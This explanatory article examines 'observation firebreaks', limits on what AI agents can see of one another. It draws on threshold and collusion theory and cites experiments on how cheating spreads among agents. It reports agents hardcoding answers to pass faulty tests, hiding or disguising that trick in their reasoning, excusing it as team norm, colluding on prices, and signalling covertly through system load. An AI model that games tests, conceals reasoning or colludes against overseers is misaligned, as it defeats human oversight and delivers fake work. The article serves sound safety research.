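# Observation firebreaks: limiting what AI systems can see of one another's activity

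## What an observation firebreak is

An observation firebreak is a deliberate limit on what one AI agent can see of another's activity. It is meant to stop misbehaviour from spreading between agents, much as a strip of cleared land stops a wildfire. An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Organisations now run many agents at once, often on shared computers, where the agents can read one another's files, copy one another's methods and leave one another messages.

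### Four agents and one file store

Suppose a company runs four agents. One checks invoices, one repairs the website's code, one drafts replies to customers' mail and one forecasts sales. No agent needs another's help, and they have no chat channel between them. But all four save their notes and finished work in one file store, each file shows which agent wrote it, and an automatic check marks every finished piece as accepted or rejected.

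Even without a chat channel, the four agents can affect one another through the file store they share. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that interact either through direct channels or by changing a shared environment.

A table can show what each agent can see of the others, with the four agents listed down the side as observers and across the top as the observed. It has twelve boxes, excluding those where an agent meets itself. When the file store is open to everyone, all twelve contain the same entry: notes, finished work and mark. The code agent might discover that it can cheat on the automatic check by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, which its instructions forbid. How far this trick can spread depends on which boxes the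 company empties by blocking access.

| Boxes the company empties | Boxes still filled | How far the trick can travel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | The other three agents can all read it |
| The invoice agent's view of the code agent | 11 | The invoice agent can still pick it up from the mail or forecast agent, if either has used it or written it down |
| Every view between the invoice and code agents on one side and the mail and forecast agents on the other | 4 | As far as the invoice agent |
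| All | 0 | It stays with the code agent |

The second row is easy to get wrong. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious instructions in groups of agents, represents this kind of table as a matrix *A*. The entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent *i* receives what agent *j* produces, and 0 if not. Each agent's answer depends on the task and on the outputs of every agent with a 1 in its row. Emptying a box turns a 1 into a 0, which blocks only the direct route. If *i* sees *k* and *k* sees *j*, the trick can still reach *i* later through *k*. To cut *i* off from *j*, the company has to break every chain from *j* to *i*.

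Mathematicians who study real wildfires have the same problem. *About the Infinite Windy Firebreak Location problem* (2022) models building a firebreak as removing the edges between two points of a network. The paper reports a proof that choosing where to build is computationally hard, even on simple networks where fire is certain to cross every remaining edge.

Preventing agents from seeing most of the others' activity may not be enough either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by forbidden means. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of just six neighbours, or about 2% of the other agents. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and on the first problem the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the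 agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents can go wrong in the same way even when they see nothing of one another's activity. In a different experiment by Vaid, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still blank. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. This is a correlated failure, in which several agents fail from a common cause without influencing one another, so a firebreak between them does not help.

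### The basic terms

Two runs of the same model are two agents. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of joint government guidance on AI agents describes each agent as having its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, memory and outputs. The separate inputs and memory matter most here, because two copies of a model share their training but neither automatically receives information about what the other is currently doing.

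A cell is a group of agents that can see one another but not agents outside the group. In the third row of the table, the agents form two cells of two. The overseer consists of the people who watch the agents and can stop them, and the systems that do so on their behalf. A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reads the agents' activity for the overseer. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a test environment in which the monitor sits outside the space where the agents work and passes its findings to human evaluators through a separate channel.

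### Six things to hide

"Activity" in the definition covers another agent's existence, actions, outputs, reasoning and score, and any verdict a monitor has reached about it. A firebreak can hide any of these and leave the rest visible. Vaid's experiments, most of them on a single OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, give a rough idea of how much each one matters.

Merely knowing that other agents exist seems to have little effect. Agents in teams of 7 and of 256 almost never cheated when the record of their teammates' work was blank (0 of 155 and 2 of 159). This knowledge probably matters more for collusion, since an agent is unlikely to look for a partner it has no reason to suspect exists.

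An agent's outputs can strongly influence other agents. When agents could see a teammate's cheating code with no mark on it, 54 of 84 cheated. Hiding the author's name but not the code seems to offer little protection. Lone agents who saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet cheated in 12 of 60 cases, up from 4 of 60, and crediting the snippet to a teammate made no difference.

Scores add to the effect. In one experiment, 96% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted copied it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell to 68%. That line is a verdict rather than a score, so the result shows that hiding verdicts is not always the safer choice. Lu's reason for hiding verdicts during tests is that an agent that learns of a monitor's findings may change its behaviour or conceal what it can do.

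The evidence on actions and reasoning is thinner. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an OpenAI agent gave its peers' activity as a reason to continue during the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from an experiment in which a fresh agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat. The fresh agent cheated on a new problem in 39% of cases, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen a blank record. Notes don't give a full view of another agent's reasoning, so the result may not apply to agents that have one.

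All these numbers depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### How it differs from other safeguards

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, such as which programs it can start and which networks it can reach. Lu gives the example of a network rule that blocks the public internet whatever the agent is planning. If the company put its four agents and their file store inside one sandbox, the agents would lose access to the outside world, but each could still read everything the others wrote. If the company instead gave each agent a private store and full internet access, it would have a firebreak with no sandbox, though probably a poor one, since the agents could communicate through a public website.

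Message filters block messages based on their content. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes a "personal firewall" for each agent that blocks invalid messages, such as ones with a threatening tone if the model tends to give in to pressure. A firebreak instead keeps agents from seeing one another's activity, whatever that activity contains. Vaid let a cheater recommend its cheat in the team chat and found no effect. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. Every agent could already read the code, so filtering out the recommendation would not have reduced the cheating.

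A circuit breaker stops activity after something has gone wrong. *Airlock* (2026) tests one in a smart-home application, where a tree of agents prepares three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The agent that read a corrupted calendar entry adopted the faulty booking in every run. Containment after the alert prevented all further wrong actions, while uncontained runs on the model Qwen 3.8 27B went on to produce 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements. A firebreak is in place from the start, so it needs no alert. But it would have been of little use here, because the agents need the calendar to prepare the rooms.

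A firebreak also does not hide the agents' activity from humans. In the company's table, the overseer would have an extra row with every box filled. In the full version, called one-way visibility, the overseer sees the agents, but the agents see neither the overseer's findings nor one another. The overseer may see everything and still not understand it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look harmless even to someone who reads all of them.

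### Two hard cases

The first hard case is an agent that sees only another agent's finished work. Say the forecast agent can open the invoice agent's monthly totals and nothing else. This arrangement is common, and Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. It counts as a partial observation firebreak if the company withheld the notes and marks to contain misbehaviour, but not if a programmer simply never connected the two folders. In the second case, the forecast agent may see just as little, but nobody has decided what the gap must stop, and nobody is likely to notice when a software update closes it.

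The partial version would not work very well if the problem spreads through the finished work itself, as it did in Vaid's experiments. Even honest work had some effect there, as 14% of agents cheated after they saw the code of six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those who saw a blank record. Agents also put more into their outputs than they need to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that pasted in raw files, including private contact keys, when a single derived fact would have been enough.

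In the second case, the mail agent notices that the file store slows down every afternoon and concludes, without opening a file or receiving a message, that another agent must be running a heavy job. Lampson (1973) described this kind of leak in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. He pointed out that a program can vary its load on the system, and that another program can read the variation as a signal. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but with the right encoding it gets through reliably as long as the effect on the system is not exactly zero. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning a path that nobody intended for communication. He also considered total isolation, in which the program may call no other program, but rejected it as impractical.

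The definition here requires only a limit and a statement of what it hides, because requiring zero leakage would exclude almost any two agents on shared hardware. The mail agent has learned from the slow server that another agent exists, so a firebreak meant to hide that agent's existence has leaked, but one meant to hide its outputs still holds. It would stop holding if the other agent varied its load on purpose, because that agent could then send any information, including its outputs, through the server's slowdowns.

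### The name

"Observation firebreak" has no established use in AI research. The figurative sense of "firebreak" is much older and comes from nuclear strategy. A U.S. Naval Institute article discussed "the conventional-nuclear firebreak" in May 1966, and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments uses the word for the conceptual line between conventional weapons, which states could still use to win wars, and nuclear weapons, which states increasingly thought they could not use that way. In AI, Mann's *From Defense AI Drift to Policy Enforcement* gives the name Firebreak to something unrelated, a tool that enforces agreed policies on military uses of AI. The closest precedent is probably in informal online discussions, where people have compared the gaps that builders leave between houses with network gateways that keep AI models from coordinating.

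Most work on the idea uses other names. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, written for financial firms, recommends boundaries between agents to limit the "blast radius" of an incident, or how much damage one compromised agent can do to the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* asks for research on "information design", meaning "what to reveal to which agents". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names the failure, which it calls "propagation and contagion". Compartmentalisation, confinement and information barriers are similar terms. None of the terms here is an exact synonym. Isolation in particular usually includes limits on what an agent can do, so it partly involves sandboxing.

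### The trade-off

Agents often coordinate through the same visibility that lets another agent, or a monitor, notice wrongdoing. When an honest agent in Vaid's experiments posted a warning in the team chat, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. A firebreak that removed the chat would also have removed the warning. Warnings did far less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated anyway. Agents also need access to check one another's claims. In one contract negotiation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, an agent reported its terms as "Approved and filed", and its lead agent could contradict this only because it could look where the approval belonged and see that it was missing. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that mutual observation declines anyway as populations of agents grow, and predicts that rules will erode where agents interact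 most and observation is weakest. Firebreaks reduce observation further, so a company that uses them has to replace the checking that agents would have done for one another, most likely with a monitor that can still see them all.

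## Cascades: agents that misbehave once they see others do so

A cascade is a chain in which each agent acts because it has seen enough others act. Unlike in contagion, where an agent picks up an instruction or habit it did not have before, the agents in a cascade already know how to misbehave and hold back only because too few others have gone first. Hiding the first offenders from the rest should then stop the chain, which is the simplest argument for an observation firebreak. The theory of cascades comes from work on riots and revolutions and is decades older than AI agents.

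### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account. It considers people deciding whether to do something, such as join a riot, when the drawbacks depend on how many others do it. A large riot is safer for each rioter than a small one, because the police are less likely to catch any given person. Each person joins once enough others have joined for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and the number or share of others required is that person's threshold. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls instigators, riot even when nobody else does.

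His main example works equally well with agents. Suppose 100 agents can all see one another and have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, ..., 99. The agent with threshold 0 misbehaves. The agent with threshold 1 has now seen one offender, so it joins, which brings in the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have misbehaved. If the second agent's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first agent would still misbehave, but no others would join because each would need to see at least two offenders.

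The two groups are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He warned against inferring what individuals are like from what their group does. An overseer who sees one agent in 100 misbehave during a test therefore learns little about the other 99.

If *F*(*x*) is the share of agents whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share that has acted by step *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first group, *F*(*r*) is one percentage point above *r* at each step until everyone has acted. In the second, *F*(1%) is still 1%, so the process stops there.

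The same sensitivity appears when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter also gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25, and changed only their spread. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumped to nearly 100.

Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So more than half of all crowds end with one rioter or none, while others from the same city could riot on a large scale.

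### Adding firebreaks

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone responds to everyone else, which is no longer true when a firebreak limits what agents can see. He noted that thresholds can be counts or shares of the group, and that the mathematics is the same either way. That equivalence holds while the size of the visible group is fixed, but not when a firebreak shrinks it.

Suppose the 100 agents are divided into ten cells of ten. The first cell holds thresholds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, the second holds 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91, and the rest follow the same pattern. Only the first cell has an instigator. If thresholds are counts, the instigator acts but the next agent in its cell needs ten examples and sees only one, so the cascade stops. If thresholds are shares of the visible group, one agent in ten is 10%, which is enough for the next agent to act. That makes 20%, which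 is enough for the one after, and so on until all ten have acted. Either way, the other 90 agents do nothing, because none of them will go first.

| Thresholds of the 100 agents | No firebreak | Ten cells, thresholds are counts | Ten cells, thresholds are shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99 | 100 act | 1 acts | 10 act |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | 1 acts | 1 acts | 10 act |

In the second row, the firebreak makes things worse if an agent's threshold is a share of the agents it sees. Without the firebreak, the instigator is one agent in 100, too small a share to prompt any other agent to misbehave, but inside a cell it is one in ten, which is enough. A firebreak limits a cascade to the cell where it starts, but it can make a small cascade easier to trigger, because a few offenders make up a larger share of a small group.

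The outcome also depends on which agents share a cell. If the first cell held the ten lowest thresholds, 0 to 9, all ten agents would act even if their thresholds were counts. Each cell is also a separate chance for a cascade. Granovetter calculated that if every incident in a city has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 35% chance of avoiding a large riot. The same arithmetic applies to ten cells that each have a 10% chance of a cascade.

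Agents may also give some peers more weight than others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, they perceive 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and join. If agents weight their peers in this way, hiding a few favoured peers could do more to prevent a cascade than hiding many strangers.

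### Kuran's hidden opposition

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, proposed an explanation for where they come from and why outsiders fail to notice them. He studied revolutions that surprised everyone, such as Iran's. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

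Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, *x*, which is how the person would vote in a secret ballot, from the public preference, *y*, which the person expresses openly. He calls it preference falsification when the two differ. Each person chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

Here *R* is the value of reputation, which grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. *N* is the value of integrity, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*. People who dislike the government stay quiet while the reputational gain from supporting it exceeds their loss of integrity. As they come to expect more open opposition, that gain shrinks until they reach their threshold and switch. Those who dislike the government most reach theirs first.

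Because people act on what they expect others to do, a change in expectations can be enough to start a cascade. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government, and this remains stable as long as people expect the opposition's share to stay below 20%. If they come to expect a larger share, everyone switches to open opposition, even if nobody's private views have changed. Conversely, in another example, nobody openly opposes the government even though a fifth of the population privately holds the most extreme position against it.

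A firebreak would stop agents of this kind from discovering how many others were willing to misbehave, so they would expect little misbehaviour. But it would not change their preferences, and if information leaked through, they could all start misbehaving at once. Good behaviour behind a firebreak would therefore be weak evidence of how the same agents would act without one.

### A simulation with AI agents

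An informal simulation published online in 2026 applied these threshold models to AI agents. In its first example, 15% of the agents privately prefer misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what their overseer wants, and the other 85% do not. The 15% hide their preference as long as they see no other agent reveal one, so an overseer would measure no misbehaviour for eight rounds. Then a small disturbance leads the agents with the lowest thresholds to act openly, others follow, and within a few rounds the measured rate reaches 15%, although the share of agents that prefer misbehaviour has not changed.

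The author then measured the warning window, the time from when 5% of the secretly misaligned agents have revealed themselves to when 95% have. An overseer who watches only the overall rate of misbehaviour has about this long to react. The window shrank from about a hundred rounds at low transparency to a handful at high transparency, where transparency means how quickly agents learn how many others have revealed themselves. It never reached zero as long as the agents had different thresholds, but agents with identical thresholds all acted in one step, which is a correlated failure rather than a cascade.

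This suggests that even a firebreak that lets some information through could be useful, because delaying what agents learn about one another gives the overseer more time. The benefit disappears if the firebreak delays the overseer just as much. The author suggests that if a monitor noticed each offender as quickly as the other agents did, it could act on the first ones without waiting for the overall rate of misbehavior to rise.

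The simulation paper also identifies the problem with small groups. If agents look at the whole population, a 15% minority can never make the visible share exceed 15%, so any member with a higher threshold stays quiet. In a small group, the same few agents can be a majority.

None of this is evidence about real agents. The author describes the figures as illustrations and says that no existing experiment supports the central premise that agents hide their preferences and respond to signs that others are revealing theirs. The curves follow from the assumptions, so the case for firebreaks depends on how well those assumptions match how real agents behave.

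### Whether agents hide what they prefer

There is good evidence that AI models sometimes conceal what they have done. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, working as a stock trader under pressure from a manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on coding problems with a test the models could trick. Two of the models left the trick out of their written reasoning, or disguised it, in nearly every case.

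Kuran's account requires an agent with a lasting preference that it doesn't act on until others do. Concealing a violation afterwards isn't enough to show this, and much of the evidence suggests a different explanation. Okamoto and colleagues collected over 6,000 rule violations by twelve models and found that in 96% of them the model openly mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. Vaid, whose coding experiments appeared in the previous section, found that within a single conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with a blank record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so the tendency seems to depend on what is in the agent's context rather than on a stable preference in the model.

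Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector, on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe measured how closely the activity resembled that of a model given permission to cheat. On a scale where working alone is 0 and explicit permission is 1, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits a simpler explanation than Kuran's: the agent had no hidden wish to cheat and took the record as a sign that cheating was allowed.

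A firebreak could prevent the misbehaviour whether seeing others misbehave creates the inclination or only releases one that was already there. But it makes the agents behind it safer only in the first case, because in the second they still have the inclination and just don't show it.

### Whether agents respond to what others do

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) is the clearest test of peer influence. The researchers ran 420 teams of three agents, using seven AI models, and gave each agent a different coding task. As in Vaid's experiments, each task had one faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating. For example, one task asked for code that identifies leap years, and the faulty test expected 1900 to be one.

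A scripted fourth teammate then posted one of two messages or stayed silent. In one message, it admitted writing the expected answer directly into its code and added that "everyone does it". In the other, it reported that it had left the test failing and explained why. Because the tasks differed, the agents could not copy the teammate's code. The experiment therefore tests cascades better than one in which the offender also supplies a working method.

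| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Most of the effect comes from DeepSeek. The GPT agents never opened the chat, so their results are not evidence about peer influence. In 86.1% of cases they had already written the expected answer into their code before the teammate spoke. Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers matter only for models that have not yet decided what to do. That fits the GPT agents but doesn't explain Gemini. Only 3.3% of Gemini agents had cheated before the message, and almost all of them cheated afterwards, whatever the teammate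 did.

Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that received the cheating message described cheating as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those whose teammate was silent. One Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". The OpenAI agent similarly pointed to its peers during the Hugging Face attack.

The experiment shows at most one step of a cascade. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything, so the real agents had little chance to influence one another. Among DeepSeek agents on teams where another real agent had posted, 65.2% of those that read the post cheated, compared with 60.0% of those that did not read it. With only 71 agents, this difference is too small to mean much.

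The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. All agents had been instructed not to discuss the tasks, but 6.3% of those told about the auditor posted about them anyway, compared with 3.2% of the rest. Kuran's model would predict more caution under observation. But most posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have been trying to reach the auditor.

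On average, the cheating message raised cheating by 3.3 percentage points and the honest message lowered it by 7.2. If the two kinds of teammate were equally common, a firebreak that hid both kinds of chat message would have slightly increased cheating overall.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with factual questions. Each AI model answered alone and then learned that several peers all agreed on a different answer. Measures that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to accept correct ones. A firebreak that hides every peer's answer is the extreme case, because it blocks helpful corrections along with misleading answers.

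Some chains of misbehavior go further than one link, as in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. But the spread depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The agents also saw the offender's working code, so some of the spread was probably contagion.

Agents may be influenced as much by what happens to offenders as by the offences themselves. Okamoto and colleagues gave procurement agents a rule that required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified one would fill for $2,800. News of what happened to other agents, such as a fine or a lucky escape from an audit, was one of several pressures that caused large failures across all twelve models. This resembles Kuran's reputation term, since a peer's escape suggests that breaking the rule carries little penalty. If so, a firebreak that hides offences but still lets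 agents learn that offenders went unpunished would miss part of the problem.

Agents can also overlook much of what others do. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether AI models learn a community's rules by interacting with its members, most learning happened early. One model kept a mistaken belief about a rule while watching other agents make 173 moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only after breaking the rule itself.

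### Whether agents count

Threshold models also assume that more offenders have more influence. Vaid tested this by varying how many accepted cheats appeared in a team's shared record.

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If every agent had a fixed threshold, this table would give Granovetter's *F* directly. For gpt-4.1, 9% of agents would be instigators, another 77% would need one example, 8% would need two or three, and 6% would need more or would never cheat. But the table is equally consistent with identical agents that cheat at random, with a probability that rises as they see more cheats.

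Either way, most of the effect comes from the first example of cheating, which makes firebreaks between cells less useful. If 9% of agents cheat unprompted and do so independently, a cell of ten has about a 61% chance of containing at least one, which is enough to lead most of the others to cheat. In a cell of three, the chance is about 25%. For gpt-5.6-luna, where 44% cheat unprompted, almost every cell of ten would contain an agent that cheats unprompted, so a barrier between cells would prevent very little cheating.

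Hu and colleagues showed each model 3, 5 or 10 pieces of code from a teammate that had learned to cheat in training, and the results differed widely between models. As the number of examples grew, the share of answers that used the teammate's main trick rose from 9% to 25% to 41% for Qwen3-235B, and from 52% to 74% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7. It barely changed for Claude Opus 5, from 15% to 17%, and stayed below 1% for GPT-5.5. All the code came from one teammate, so the increases were a response to more examples rather than more offenders. They may also partly reflect learning, since ten examples teach the trick better than three.

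Adding peers doesn't always increase the pressure to conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to match a group. All of the AI models tested conformed to some extent, but ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less. Models may respond to the share of peers who agree, which is the same whether five or ten are unanimous. Or they may respond to the number of peers, but five was already enough to sway any model that was going to conform.

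Small cells make each offender more persuasive if agents respond to the share of their teammates who misbehave, but are harmless or helpful if agents respond to the number. A direct test would show agents one cheater among three teammates and then one cheater among thirty.

The Asch study also found that models conformed readily when the group's answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was very different. An agent may therefore have a lower threshold for small offences than for serious ones. The study suggests that a few peers could move a model a long way through small, plausible steps. Capping the number of agents in a cell would not prevent this.

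Threshold models leave out the agents that object. In Vaid's teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did when two honest agents posted warnings. In the large networks, cheating reached 30% without warnings and 12% with them. If a company divides its agents into cells, some cells may have a cheater but no agent that objects.

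## Collusion: what agents can sustain with and without seeing one another

Agents in a cascade don't have to agree on anything, because each one responds to what it sees others do. Collusion, in which agents coordinate against the interests of those they work for or of third parties, is harder to sustain. Suppose two agents review each other's code. If both approve everything, both get good marks. But either could get an even better mark by reporting the other's mistakes, so the arrangement lasts only if something discourages reporting.

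Economists who study price fixing usually conclude that companies can sustain it only if they can see when a partner breaks the agreement. If that also holds for AI agents, an observation firebreak should make collusion harder.

### Why colluders watch one another

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of policing. A company that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that sticks to it, so its partners need to detect the cut, which they then match, removing the gain. If they detect cuts slowly or miss many of them, Stigler expected them to settle on a price only slightly above the competitive one, where cheating gains little, so poor visibility may reduce collusion without ending it.

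Stigler also showed that small chances of detection add up over many price cuts. If a rival has probability *p* of hearing about a price cut for one customer, it has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of hearing about at least one of *n* such cuts. When *p* is 1%, that probability is 63% for 100 customers and more than 99.99% for 1,000. A firebreak that lets through one action in a hundred could still allow agents to police each other if their arrangement involves hundreds of actions.

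Governments often open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's offer. Stigler called this the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts, and predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who report prices fully. A company that showed every agent the audit results of all the others would similarly help colluding agents detect any that broke their agreement.

Partners also have to agree on an arrangement before they can sustain it. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) distinguishes information about past behaviour, which partners use to police an agreement, from communication about future intentions, which helps them reach one. Many different arrangements can be stable, so partners that cannot communicate may fail to settle on one. A firebreak that hides finished work but leaves a chat channel open makes an agreement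 harder to police but does nothing to stop partners from reaching one.

### How long a deviation must stay hidden

Overgaard and Møllgaard also calculate how long agents can take to notice a deviation and still sustain collusion. Let *C* be an agent's profit per period when everyone colludes, *N* its profit when everyone competes, and *D* its profit when it deviates while the others still collude. The discount factor *δ* is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth now. The agents collude until they notice a deviation and then compete forever.

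An agent that keeps colluding earns *C* in every period, which is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total. An agent that deviates earns *D* for *k* periods, until the others respond, and *N* from then on. That is worth

[(1 − *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>)*D* + *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>*N*]/(1 − *δ*)

Colluding is at least as good as deviating when *C* ≥ *D* − *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*D* − *N*), which rearranges to

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

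Suppose *D* is 15, *C* is 10, *N* is 5 and *δ* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Since 0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53 and 0.9<sup>7</sup> is 0.48, collusion survives a lag of six periods but not seven.

| Periods before the others respond | Total value of deviating | Total value of colluding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 100 |
| 6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 7 | 102.2 | 100 |
| 12 | 121.8 | 100 |

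A short delay therefore does nothing to prevent collusion in this model, and the delay needed depends heavily on how patient the agents are. Collusion survives a lag of 68 periods when the discount factor *δ* is 0.99, but fails at a lag of two when *δ* is 0.7. For AI agents, *δ* can also include the chance that the same agents will still work together in the next period. A company that often gives its agents new partners lowers *δ*, so a shorter delay is enough.

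Hiding most deviations may not be enough either. In another version of the model, the others notice each deviation at once with probability *i*, and otherwise never notice it. Collusion then survives if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/[(*D* − *C*) + *i*(*C* − *N*)]

With the same profits and a discount factor of 0.9, collusion can be sustained as long as *i* is at least 11%, so the firebreak would have to hide almost nine deviations in ten to prevent it.

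Price-fixers deviate from collusion by cutting prices, while the two code reviewers deviate by reporting honestly, which is what their overseer wants. A firebreak therefore works against collusion here by hiding a reviewer's honest report from the partner who would punish it. However, the condition shows only when collusion can last, and agents that could sustain it may never start.

### When agents see only a noisy signal

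Many firebreaks will leave agents with some indirect evidence of what the others are doing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies companies that see the market price but not how much their rivals produce. A low price could mean that a partner has broken the agreement by producing too much, or that demand has fallen. In their model, the companies collude until the price drops below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed time, and then go back to colluding.

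This example uses the same profits as before, a discount factor of 0.9 and five periods of competition after each low price. If random changes in demand cause a low price 10% of the time, colluding is worth about 87, compared with 100 under perfect observation and 50 under permanent competition. An agent gains nothing by cheating if that would raise the chance of a low price to at least 47%. Noise therefore makes collusion less profitable, but ends it only when the signal depends too little on what the agents do.

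In Green and Porter's model, no company cheats. The companies know that a low price reflects weak demand, but they respond with a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable without that threat. Green and Porter therefore rejected the common view that repeated price wars show collusion failing. By the same reasoning, an overseer who sees agents occasionally compete with each other can't conclude that they have stopped colluding.

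Noise can also delay the detection of cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detection to a game of dice in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20. That could easily be bad luck, since it is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Losing 400 of 1,000 rounds is the same rate of loss, but almost seven standard deviations above the expected number. Agents that interact thousands of times a day could collect that much evidence quickly.

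### Pricing agents that can and cannot see their rivals

Several recent experiments put AI agents in charge of prices and vary what they can see. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents sell the same product for up to 1,000 rounds. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rival's past prices. The researchers told some agents to value future profits (patient agents) and others to maximise only the current round's profit (myopic agents). The competitive price was about $1.47, and the two sellers' joint profit would have been highest at about $1.92.

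| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see the rival's prices | 22% above competitive | 57% above |
| Both patient, one cannot see the rival's prices | 7% above | 42% above |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% above | 36% above |
| Both myopic | About 0% | 29% below |

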